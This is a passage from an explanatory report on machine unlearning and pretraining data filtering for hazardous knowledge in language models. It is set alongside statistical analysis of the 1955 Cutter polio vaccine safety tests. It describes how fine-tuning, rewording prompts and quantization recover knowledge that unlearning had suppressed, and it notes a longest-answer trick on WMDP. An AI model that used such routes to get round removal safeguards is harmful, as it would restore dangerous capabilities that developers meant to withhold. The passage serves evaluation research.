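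Even if the retraining claim is fully met, it may cover less than people expect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact unlearning removes only the additional knowledge that came from the chosen documents. If models trained with Tennick's 40 pages answer a question about plum bread correctly 90 percent of the time, and models trained without them manage 85 percent, then exact unlearning lowers the score by only five percentage points, because the rest came from other documents or from the model's general grasp of baking.

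They call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the chosen documents are only examples. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any document that expresses the concept. In their terms, removing dangerous knowledge is unlearning, while honouring one person's request to delete their data is untraining.

This is closer to what a safety claim needs, but it makes the reference model harder to specify. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that listing every document that expresses a concept may be impossible in practice, and that general abilities may come from so many documents that there is no natural set to leave out. Researchers who work on other companies' models often do not know the training data, so the documents they use for unlearning may never have been in it.

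### Removal and suppression

Much of what researchers call unlearning does not aim to make a model match one retrained without the unwanted content. Yoon and colleagues list methods that make certain words less likely, scramble the model's internal activity on certain topics, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to decline, or filter its inputs and outputs. They argue that these methods need other names because none of them produces that match. When such a method hides knowledge that is still in the model, the result is suppression.

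The clearest example is a model that has the knowledge but refuses to reveal it. Such a model can satisfy the output claim, which *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) formalizes by requiring that, for any query, the probability of the answer revealing the forbidden knowledge stays below a small tolerance. This standard is demanding because it covers every possible query and testers can try only some of them, but it doesn't restrict what the weights contain.

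Suppression may be enough for a model that a company hosts, and Yoon and colleagues accept that it often is. It is much weaker protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a simple case in which researchers train a model to stop reporting one attribute of its inputs, and the output for that attribute becomes small. The attribute may be gone from the model, or a small change to the model may bring it back. To show that it was still there, the researchers must show that the altered model again distinguishes inputs with the attribute from inputs without it, not just that the output rises.

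M. V. Veldee's suggestion that a protein coating hid live virus from the tissue culture test raised the same problem for the vaccine.

### Knowledge that returns by another route

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) and Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removing data, however well a developer does it, does not guarantee removing capability. *UnUnlearning*, the second paper, gives the example of a model that has the concepts "cat", "big", "striped" and "gallops". A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay so that the model can still reason about zebras. A user can then restore the model's ability to reason about tigers by writing in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

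The paper states its general claim as M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X), where M is the original model, M′ is the treated one, and X is the forbidden material. This means that, with a suitable prompt, the treated model gives about the same answers as the original. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning is insufficient, and that developers also have to filter prompts and answers.

Bogen and colleagues point out that high school chemistry contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be far too broad. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs showing the character.

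The capability claim therefore does not follow from the data claim or the retraining claim, but removal may still be useful. Someone who has to type the missing knowledge into a prompt already has it, and some dangerous procedures may depend on experimental details that nobody could deduce from a textbook. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a user may already have a recipe and need the model only to explain the difficult steps. If the model can search the web, the user may not have to supply anything. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* therefore treats removal from a whole system as a separate goal, which covers stored memory and search indexes as well as weights.

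Later writers have mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about its implications. Yoon and colleagues reply that a retrained model is behaving correctly when it answers from permitted documents. If a developer wants the model to stay silent anyway, that is a policy about outputs, and the developer should describe and test it as one. This clarifies the terms, but a developer worried about weapons still has the same problem.

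*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) considers removed knowledge that is harmless, such as a user's own records, and that people want the model to use when they put it back in the prompt. In tests on two small models, all six unlearning methods damaged this ability, in some cases completely. Shumailov and colleagues had expected imperfect unlearning to make the problem of reintroduced knowledge worse, but here unlearning often left models unable to use a fact given in the prompt. This may not mean stronger protection against misuse, because some of the treated models produced strings of nonsense, which suggests damage rather than clean removal, and Peng and colleagues could restore the ability by adding a term to the training objective.

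### Facts with more than one use

Many facts can be used for both medicine and harm, and none of the four claims establishes which of them a developer should remove. Bogen and colleagues think some items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough to remove from the data. For most items, the choice is less clear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting how to make a bomb should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, lists deciding what to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges.

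The capability claim is also difficult because what a model enables depends on who uses it. A harmless detail about a chemical reaction may be all that a particular user lacks. The claim is therefore incomplete until the developer specifies the task, the user's skills, and the tools and documents they have.

### What counts as a residue

The same finding can be a residue, meaning something hazardous that the removal left behind, under one claim and irrelevant to another.

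| Claim | Residue | Not a residue |
|---|---|---|
| Data claim | A hazardous document, or a copy of one, still in the training data | Knowledge the model deduced from permitted documents |
| Retraining claim | Influence of the removed documents that a retrained model would not show | A correct answer that retrained models also give |
| Capability claim | Meaningful help with the dangerous task, by any route the developer's claim covers | A hazardous document from which the model learned nothing useful |
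| Output claim | An answer that reveals the knowledge | Knowledge that stays in the weights and never appears |

The retraining claim can also be false when no residue in this sense remains. If the treated model produces gibberish about bread, the output reveals no recipe but shows that the model differs from a retrained one.

These distinctions matter particularly for a relearning test, in which researchers briefly train a treated model further to see whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Fast relearning is evidence against the retraining claim only if a model that never saw the documents would learn more slowly. The reason for the speed matters less for the capability claim about an open-weight model, because if a few hours of cheap training could make the model dangerous, a user can do that training whether the knowledge was hidden in the weights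 or the model was quick to learn it.

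## What remains after data filtering and unlearning

In relearning tests of most well-known unlearning methods, the removed knowledge has usually come back after very little training. Data filtering resisted relearning much better in a large public experiment in 2025, although filters also miss some hazardous content. Nearly all of this work uses small models and questions chosen to be safe to publish, so it is better evidence about the methods than about how dangerous any particular product is.

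### What WMDP measures

Most of these experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 4,157 questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the questions cover material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an average score of 25 percent.

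Experts had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used these to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. This inference is safe only if the low score reflects missing knowledge rather than suppression. The same researchers think that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. High scores can also mislead because some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions.

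### How RMU works

The best-known method from this work is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations partway through the model, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

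The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text, such as selected biology papers, and a "retain set" of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, chooses one layer, and picks a random direction u that stays the same throughout. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

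forget loss = average of ‖a − c·u‖² over the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖a − a₀‖² over the ordinary text

Here a stands for the activations at the chosen layer of the model being modified, and a₀ for those in the frozen copy. The double bars denote distance, c sets how far the method pushes the activations, and α sets how much weight it gives to preserving ordinary text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) give this form in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. Li and colleagues describe a closely related method called CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in a subject and those for a prompt that calls it an expert.

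The first results looked very good. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its computer security score from 42.9 to 24.9 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers from the treated model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the answers to two questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on an untreated model with 34 billion weights, but the treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that CUT did more than mask the information.

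The training objective only requires the activations at one layer to change, so a model can meet it while the facts remain in its weights. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough, which left the weights in every other layer unchanged. Probes and prompts are poor tests for any facts that remain, because they are used while the activations are still scrambled.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

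If researchers running a relearning test retrain a model on the same facts they later ask about, a high score does not show whether the knowledge survived unlearning or was learned again in retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others. They chose facts for which knowing one does not help in guessing another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.

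They first applied an unlearning method to the whole set of facts, then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. If the method had erased the facts, retraining should not help with those 157, because it did not include their answers. If the method had only trained the model not to give answers of this kind, retraining on some of them might bring back the rest.

They tried RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using sets of historical years, general knowledge and WMDP questions. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other material, and reported the result as a ratio:

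recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on facts the model had learned in pretraining. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because some correct answers are guesses. If the original model scored 75 percent, a model that had lost all these facts would still have a recovery rate of 33 percent by guessing, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about four-fifths of the knowledge came back.

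Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on other material had fallen to 25 percent, but retraining still restored most of the model's knowledge of the years in which historical events happened.

The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then tried to remove those facts. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, close to chance, although RMU's was still high. This shows that the test can give a low recovery rate, which makes the 88 percent more convincing. Studies that insert facts and then remove them therefore probably overstate how well unlearning works, since a developer needs to remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

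Deeb and Roger do not treat a clean test result as proof of removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Restoring some facts would then not restore the others.

### Tests that alter the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods. They used eight to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran 11 tests on the 65 resulting versions of the model. In five tests, they searched for prompts that would bring out the knowledge. In the other six, they altered the model itself by changing its weights or its activations as it ran.

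| Method | Biology score, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best alteration | Writing quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
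| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

These results are for the best version of each method. Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between forgetting and general ability. When tested only with prompts, it scored 28 percent, close to guessing, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought the score back up to 66 percent.

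The fine-tuning tests used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the increase may come from better guessing, since the longest answer is often right. But seven of the eight methods ended well above the 46 percent that a model can score by picking the longest answer, and one step is very little training for learning a field of biology. Only TAR resisted the fine-tuning, and the model treated with it could barely write fluently.

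The same tests are also useful to a company that hosts its model without publishing the weights. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt searches. In 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat confidential prompt attacks supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A developer can therefore fine-tune a private copy to get a cautious estimate of what users might one day extract by prompting. All 65 versions came from one original model, however, and other models may behave differently.

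Unlearned knowledge may return even when nobody is trying to recover it. People who run open-weight models often quantize them, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that found unlearning can be brittle under quantization. Rounding adds no information about biology, so any knowledge that reappears must already have been in the weights.

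Rewording a question is sometimes enough to recover information that unlearning was meant to remove. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* gives the example of an invented writer, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. After the unlearning method RMU was applied, a model produced nonsense when a question about the father named the writer. When the question instead mentioned "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", the model gave the father's profession correctly. Across many such indirect questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7 percent.

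### Unlearning methods in 2026

RMU has not become more reliable on newer models. Atil and colleagues tested it on four, using a score that multiplies forgetting by general ability after correcting both for guessing. Untreated models score slightly under 0.3 because they do not know all the hazardous answers. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but the gain was 0.01 or nothing on the other three. Their own improved version did best on three models but scored zero on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Under their formula, that zero means the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

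The most promising recent result comes from *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), which first examines why unlearning is so easy to reverse. The paper found that the usual methods change the weights mostly along directions that the model also uses for ordinary text, such as common words and broad terms like "virus". Fine-tuning on related material changes the weights along the same directions, so it easily undoes the unlearning. In the part of one model that the paper analysed, the 50 most heavily used directions accounted for 33 to 41 percent of the change made by earlier methods and 34 percent of the change made by a fine-tuning attacker.

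RepSelect calculates the change to the model that would make the hazardous text less likely, then shrinks that change along its dominant directions before applying it. The remaining edit affects features more specific to the hazardous text, and only about 6 percent of the edit falls along the 50 shared directions.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five sets of material. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's output on ordinary text by a fixed amount, so that no method could score better just by damaging the model more. They then retrained the models for ten passes over related text and measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers. In all 15 combinations, the reduction in this probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best alternative.

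Those multiples are large partly because the alternatives had almost no lasting effect, so the absolute figures are more informative. On biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B assigned the correct answer an average probability of 1.7 percent after RepSelect and 3.3 percent after retraining. General knowledge stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. RepSelect was less effective at removing a tendency to write about animal abuse, where the probability rose from 12.8 to 17.8 percent.

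This is good evidence that unlearning need not be shallow, but it comes from the people who developed the method. The developers of CUT also reported that it withstood attack, and later researchers found tests that related methods failed. Sondej and colleagues did test an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked, and that attacker recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. This could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was poorly chosen, and they invite others to design better attacks.

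*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) pairs each hazardous question with a similar harmless one to try to protect legitimate science. The method records the activations that the harmless questions produce and allows only changes to the model that leave those activations almost untouched. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hazardous requests that the model answered fell from 17.9 to 1.5 percent, and it still answered all 519 harmless test questions.

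But its score on WMDP's computer security questions barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. Results from SmolLM3-3B support this, since that model almost never refused hazardous requests before treatment and did not start afterwards. The method did lower the multiple-choice score substantially on Granite-4.2-3B, but general knowledge fell as well, from 52.4 to 32.3 percent.

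Ronchetti also reports that 100 steps of retraining recovered none of the lost accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B, but the model had lost only about one percentage point, so there was little to recover. A relearning test provides little evidence about a method unless the method first removed something the test can measure.

### Damage to harmless knowledge

Broad tests such as MMLU can hide serious damage because only a few of their questions cover subjects close to the removed material. Li and colleagues noticed this in their first experiments, where the unlearning method CUT preserved scores in college biology and computer science but sharply lowered them in introductory virology and computer security.

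Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, wrote a test for this kind of loss. They used GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, to produce 100 harmless expert-level questions in each of two fields, biology and computer security, on topics close to WMDP's. They also tried to extract the removed knowledge with several kinds of prompt, and recorded the highest score that any of them achieved. For biology in Llama-3-8B, they found:

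| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best extraction | General knowledge | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 38% |

The models treated with RMU and simNPO score almost the same when asked directly. When prompts are designed to extract the hazardous knowledge, simNPO's score rises to 60 percent and RMU's hardly changes. But RMU's score on harmless questions about related topics fell from 100 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The treated model seems to have stopped working on the whole subject, which would also explain why prompts could not extract anything. All of these tests used prompts. Che and colleagues also found that prompts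 recovered little from a similar model treated with RMU, but fine-tuning recovered much more.

A human expert checked the harmless questions on computer security, but nobody with specialist knowledge checked those on biology. There are only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the losses are between 52 and 74 points, and faulty questions would not easily explain them, since the untreated model gave the expected answer to every question.

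Multiple-choice questions may understate the damage, because a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a sensible answer. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took keywords from harmful texts and wrote harmless open-ended questions around them. For example, a harmful sentence containing the word "mix" could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. On up to 75.2 percent of these questions, treated models gave extremely poor answers, often incomplete or unintelligible, although the original model could answer them.

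Ko and colleagues also report a figure of 98.7 percent for questions on unrelated subjects. They trained another model to find questions that the treated model would fail, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, but it does show that failures can occur far from the removed subject. When they tried to repair the gaps by adding the lost knowledge to the retain set and unlearning again, new gaps appeared elsewhere.

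### What a filter catches and what it misses

Data filtering avoids the difficulty of editing a finished model, but it requires finding the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a two-stage filter.

The first stage uses a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers related to WMDP's biology questions. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents without further review.

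The second stage is a small language model trained to tell papers with hazardous content from ordinary biology and general text. It scores only the documents that the first stage flagged, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Without this stage, the filter would also discard many harmless documents that use the listed terms. The second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the main model.

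A filter with a high success rate can still miss many hazardous documents. Suppose a training set has one billion documents, one million of them hazardous, and a filter catches 99 percent of the hazardous ones. It misses 10,000. If it discards 8.42 percent of all documents, as the keyword stage alone would, more than 83 million of the 84.2 million it removes are harmless.

The second stage examines only the documents that the first stage flags, so it cannot catch hazardous documents that the first stage missed. It saves harmless text from removal, but it also leaves more hazardous documents in the data. If each stage correctly flags 99 percent of the hazardous documents it examines, then out of a million, the first passes on 990,000 and the second removes 980,100 of those. The filter leaves 19,900 hazardous documents, almost twice the 10,000 that the first stage would have left by itself.

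Running the same filter again would not help, since it would give the same result for each document. The missed documents are like the virus particles that formaldehyde could not reach. A different filter might catch some of them, but several filters could miss a document for the same reason, such as that it is in another language or describes a technique in everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues mention the many languages of web text among the known difficulties of filtering.

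Training a model on the data that remains after filtering, then testing it on the hazardous subject, is more useful than counting the documents the filter missed, because a model can learn much more from some documents than from others. A single clear manual is a greater concern than ten thousand copies of one vague news article.

### Models trained without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of the same data. All used the same design and the same amount of training text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter used only the keyword stage and removed every document it flagged. Another used both stages for the last part of training, when developers often add more specialised text. In that part, it removed 4.96 percent of documents, compared with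 9.36 percent for the strictest filter.

The researchers tested biology knowledge in two ways that made guessing tricks less useful. They dropped the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they ran a separate test in which the model did not see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the separate test. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking (which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting), an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text.

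Further training reversed the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed material, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the unlearned ones. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text made circuit breaking fail quickly but did not raise the filtered models' scores. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model for its own business could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

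This experiment also provides a comparison for the earlier relearning tests. The filtered models never saw most of the documents and learned the material slowly, so the quick recovery in unlearned models is much more likely to be old knowledge returning.

The resistance has limits. The longest retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, a small effort for a well-funded group. The models were also small, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining textbooks and papers, but this experiment cannot show how much.

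Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The researchers also tested the models on high school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of the general tests because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. The effect on legitimate virology therefore remains largely unmeasured, even though the unlearning experiments suggest that damage would be greatest in those two subjects.

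Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

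O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this for companies that host their own models. Such a company could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database and let only approved researchers use it with the model.

They also trained the filtered models on false information about the removed topics, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at biology questions.

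O'Brien and colleagues published their filter, data and models. They note that several commercial developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have mentioned filtering hazardous material from pretraining data, but that none has said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

### How the two residues differ

The usual unlearning methods leave most of the removed knowledge in the weights. An attacker only has to undo the change that hides it, and training on a small amount of related or even unrelated text can be enough. Filtering leaves what the model learned from documents the filter missed and whatever it can infer from permitted ones. To get more, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. This difference is substantial for an open-weight model, which anyone can train further.

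RepSelect may narrow the gap, but the two results are not yet comparable. Sondej and colleagues retrained their biology models on 282 short texts, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, so RepSelect may not withstand the larger test. Sondej and colleagues also mention a method between filtering and unlearning, in which developers train a new model from scratch to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model doesn't inherit the old weights, but training it takes about as much compute as pretraining.

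If a developer finds after training that its filter missed some hazardous documents, it must either retrain the model or use unlearning. Unlearning may be enough for a hosted model, but if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the evidence so far favours retraining, or at least a relearning test as demanding as the one used on the filtered models.

Filtering is in one respect harder to evaluate than unlearning, where the same model can be compared before and after treatment. To measure what a filter achieved, O'Brien and colleagues had to train a second model on the unfiltered data. A company is unlikely to pay to train a very large model twice just for that comparison, so it would have to rely on smaller experiments and assume that the filter works equally well at full size.

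## What a clean test result proves

Cutter's vaccine passed the required safety tests, and many models in the unlearning experiments scored close to chance until researchers retrained them. A clean result may mean that the hazard is gone, that the sample missed it, or that the test failed to detect it. Cornfield and colleagues calculated the probabilities for vaccine, and some of their reasoning applies to AI models.

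### How often a contaminated lot passes

Their calculation begins with an ideal case. Virus particles float in the fluid at random and independently of one another, and a single live particle always produces a visible infection in the test. If the fluid contains m particles per cc and the laboratory tests v cc, the sample contains mv particles on average, though any one sample may contain more or fewer. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives the chance of exactly x particles:

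chance of x particles = e^(−mv) × (mv)^x ÷ x!

A contaminated lot passes when x is zero, and then everything after the first factor equals 1:

chance of a false negative = e^(−mv)

With 5 live particles per litre and a 500 cc test, mv, the average number of live particles in the sample, is 2.5. The test therefore passes e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent, of lots with this much live virus. Doubling the sample squares this probability, reducing it to 0.7 percent.

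The requirements adopted on 26 May 1955 went well beyond a single test of this size. Makers had to test two 500 cc samples of each single-strain preparation, taken three days apart, and then 1,500 cc of the mixed vaccine. The monkey test added only 50 cc, at 2.5 cc for each of at least 20 animals. The Public Health Service noted that the amendments also made uniform sampling compulsory.

Cornfield and colleagues estimated that a preparation with 5 particles per litre would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all these tests, if the mixed vaccine contained live virus at the same level. If the other two strains are clean, mixing dilutes the virus to a third of that level, and the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,800.

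| Live particles per litre | Chance of passing one 500 cc test | Chance of passing 2,500 cc of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero |
| 5 | 8% | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 78% |

The last row matters because lots were large. The 40 lots that the government had released by 27 April averaged about 260,000 cc, enough for 260,000 injections. At 0.1 particles per litre, such a lot would contain about 26 live particles and would still pass the larger set of tests 78 percent of the time. Testing a bigger sample makes it possible to reliably detect lower levels of contamination, but a test would have to use the whole lot to reliably detect any level.

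The formula also holds only if the particles are scattered independently, but virus can clump. If the same 5 particles per litre float in clumps of ten, a litre contains half a clump on average, and a 500 cc test passes 78 percent of lots instead of 8 percent. The few children who receive a clump get ten particles at once.

### When the test misses virus in the sample

Cornfield and colleagues then dropped the assumption that one live particle always produces an infection in the culture. Suppose it does so only with probability p, regardless of what the other particles do. A sample with z particles then shows nothing with probability (1 − p)^z. Averaging this over all possible values of z gives:

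chance of a false negative = e^(−pmv)

A test that detects each particle with probability p = 0.1 is no better than a perfect test on a tenth of the sample. Estimates from electron microscope photographs suggested that p for poliovirus in tissue culture might be between 1/30 and 1/60. If p was 1/30, a vaccine lot with 5 particles per litre would pass a 500 cc test 92 percent of the time, and would still pass 66 percent of the time if 2,500 cc were tested.

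The makers already had plenty of data on how their cultures responded to diluted virus, but these data could not determine p, the chance that the test detects a particle. The formula predicts that the share of infected bottles is 1 − e^(−pmv), where p appears only multiplied by m, the number of particles per litre. A perfect test on a fluid with 5 particles per litre therefore gives the same results at every dilution as a test that detects one particle in 30 on a fluid with 150 particles per litre. Cornfield and colleagues compared some of the data with the formula and found good agreement. This supports the idea that particles are scattered at random, at least over the first three days of treatment, but doesn't show how many particles the test misses.

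Finding p requires counting the particles by another method. An electron microscope could count them, but its photographs could not show which ones were still infectious. In June 1955, the Public Health Service admitted that it could not yet answer some basic questions about the tissue culture test, such as how long technicians should watch a culture before calling it negative.

### Is a child more sensitive than the test?

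A low value of p, the chance that the test detects a given live particle, does not matter if the particle is equally unlikely to infect a child. Cornfield and colleagues therefore wrote that the crucial assumption was that the test is at least as sensitive to live virus as a human being. They expected only ever to have indirect evidence about this, since nobody could inject children with measured amounts of live virus.

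Some of that evidence was reassuring. In a three-year study of 156 households, John Fox of Tulane University and colleagues recorded 240 poliovirus infections and no paralysis. They estimated that one in 710 infections caused paralysis. But these people had caught the virus by mouth rather than by injection, and an infected child who stays well can still infect others.

More direct evidence came from retests of Cutter's own vaccine. Immediately after the incident, a group of laboratories tested 16 of the 17 numbered sub-lots in tissue culture. They also tested nine of them in 391 ordinary monkeys, and ten in 178 monkeys that were given cortisone, which weakens resistance to infection, and then injected in the spine. Six of the 16 sub-lots had caused an abnormal number of polio cases, and the laboratories found live virus in all six. The government's report of August 1955 had counted only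 three. The laboratories also found live virus in two sub-lots that had not been linked to an excess of cases, one in tissue culture and the other in the cortisone-treated monkeys.

Cornfield and colleagues concluded that, for these lots, the tests were as sensitive to the virus as children were, and probably more so. The laboratories used less than six litres in the tissue culture tests, an average of under 375 cc per sub-lot, which was far less than the new rules required. But a sub-lot counted as positive if any of the three methods found virus, so the result does not show that tissue culture alone would have caught all six. The six were also contaminated heavily enough to cause a visible outbreak, so they are weak evidence of how well the tests detect smaller amounts.

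Makers released another 37.5 million cc of vaccine under the new rules by the end of 1955, with no known polio cases linked to it. Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that the makers had improved their production at the same time, so nobody could tell how much the tests had contributed to the vaccine's safety.

### The Idaho lots in monkeys

In *Detecting Poliovirus in Vaccine Lots Used in Idaho in 1955*, Eklund, Hadlow and colleagues (1959) compared monkeys and children directly, using 6039 and 6058, the two Cutter lots behind the Idaho outbreak. About 32,000 Idaho children aged six to eight had received vaccine from one of these lots, and 17 had become paralysed. Blood samples from an earlier study suggested that about half the children were already immune to type 1, which would put the paralysis rate among the rest at about 1 in 1,000.

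The researchers gave each monkey large doses of cortisone and injected 6 cc of vaccine into places where the virus was known to grow, including the brain, spinal cord, tonsils and brown fat. Lot 6039 caused paralytic polio in nearly half the monkeys whose spinal cord injection succeeded. Dividing a half by one in 1,000, the rate for children, gives their estimate that the monkeys were at least 500 times as sensitive as children. The estimate fits lot 6039 better than lot 6058, which paralysed monkeys at about a third of the rate. But the researchers tested lot 6058 at least six months later, and its virus may have declined in storage.

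Even this method often missed virus in a lot that certainly contained it. Eklund and colleagues recovered type 1 virus from only 11 of 40 rhesus monkeys injected with lot 6039. At that rate, a test on five monkeys would miss type 1 virus about one time in five. No single tissue gave consistent results, so they had to examine blood, brown fat and spinal cord. They found no type 1 virus in ten African green monkeys, although three of ten rhesus monkeys injected the same day had it.

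The vaccine may also have interfered with the test. When the researchers added the preservative merthiolate to lot 6058, they recovered type 1 virus from 4 of 11 monkeys, compared with 1 of 10 that received the untreated vaccine. They suggested that the type 2 component had been suppressing the growth of type 1 and that merthiolate removed this effect. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance.

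Eklund and colleagues thought a vaccine that harmed no monkeys in such a test was very unlikely to harm children. This is reasonable for a single child but less so for a large lot, because a very small sample of monkeys can miss a rare risk even if monkeys are much more sensitive than children. Suppose a lot would paralyse one child in 100,000 and monkeys are 500 times as sensitive. Each monkey then has a 1 in 200 chance of paralysis, and all 20 monkeys in a test would escape it about 90 percent of the time. If the lot were used for 260,000 injections, it would paralyse two or three children.

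### The suspect Wyeth lot

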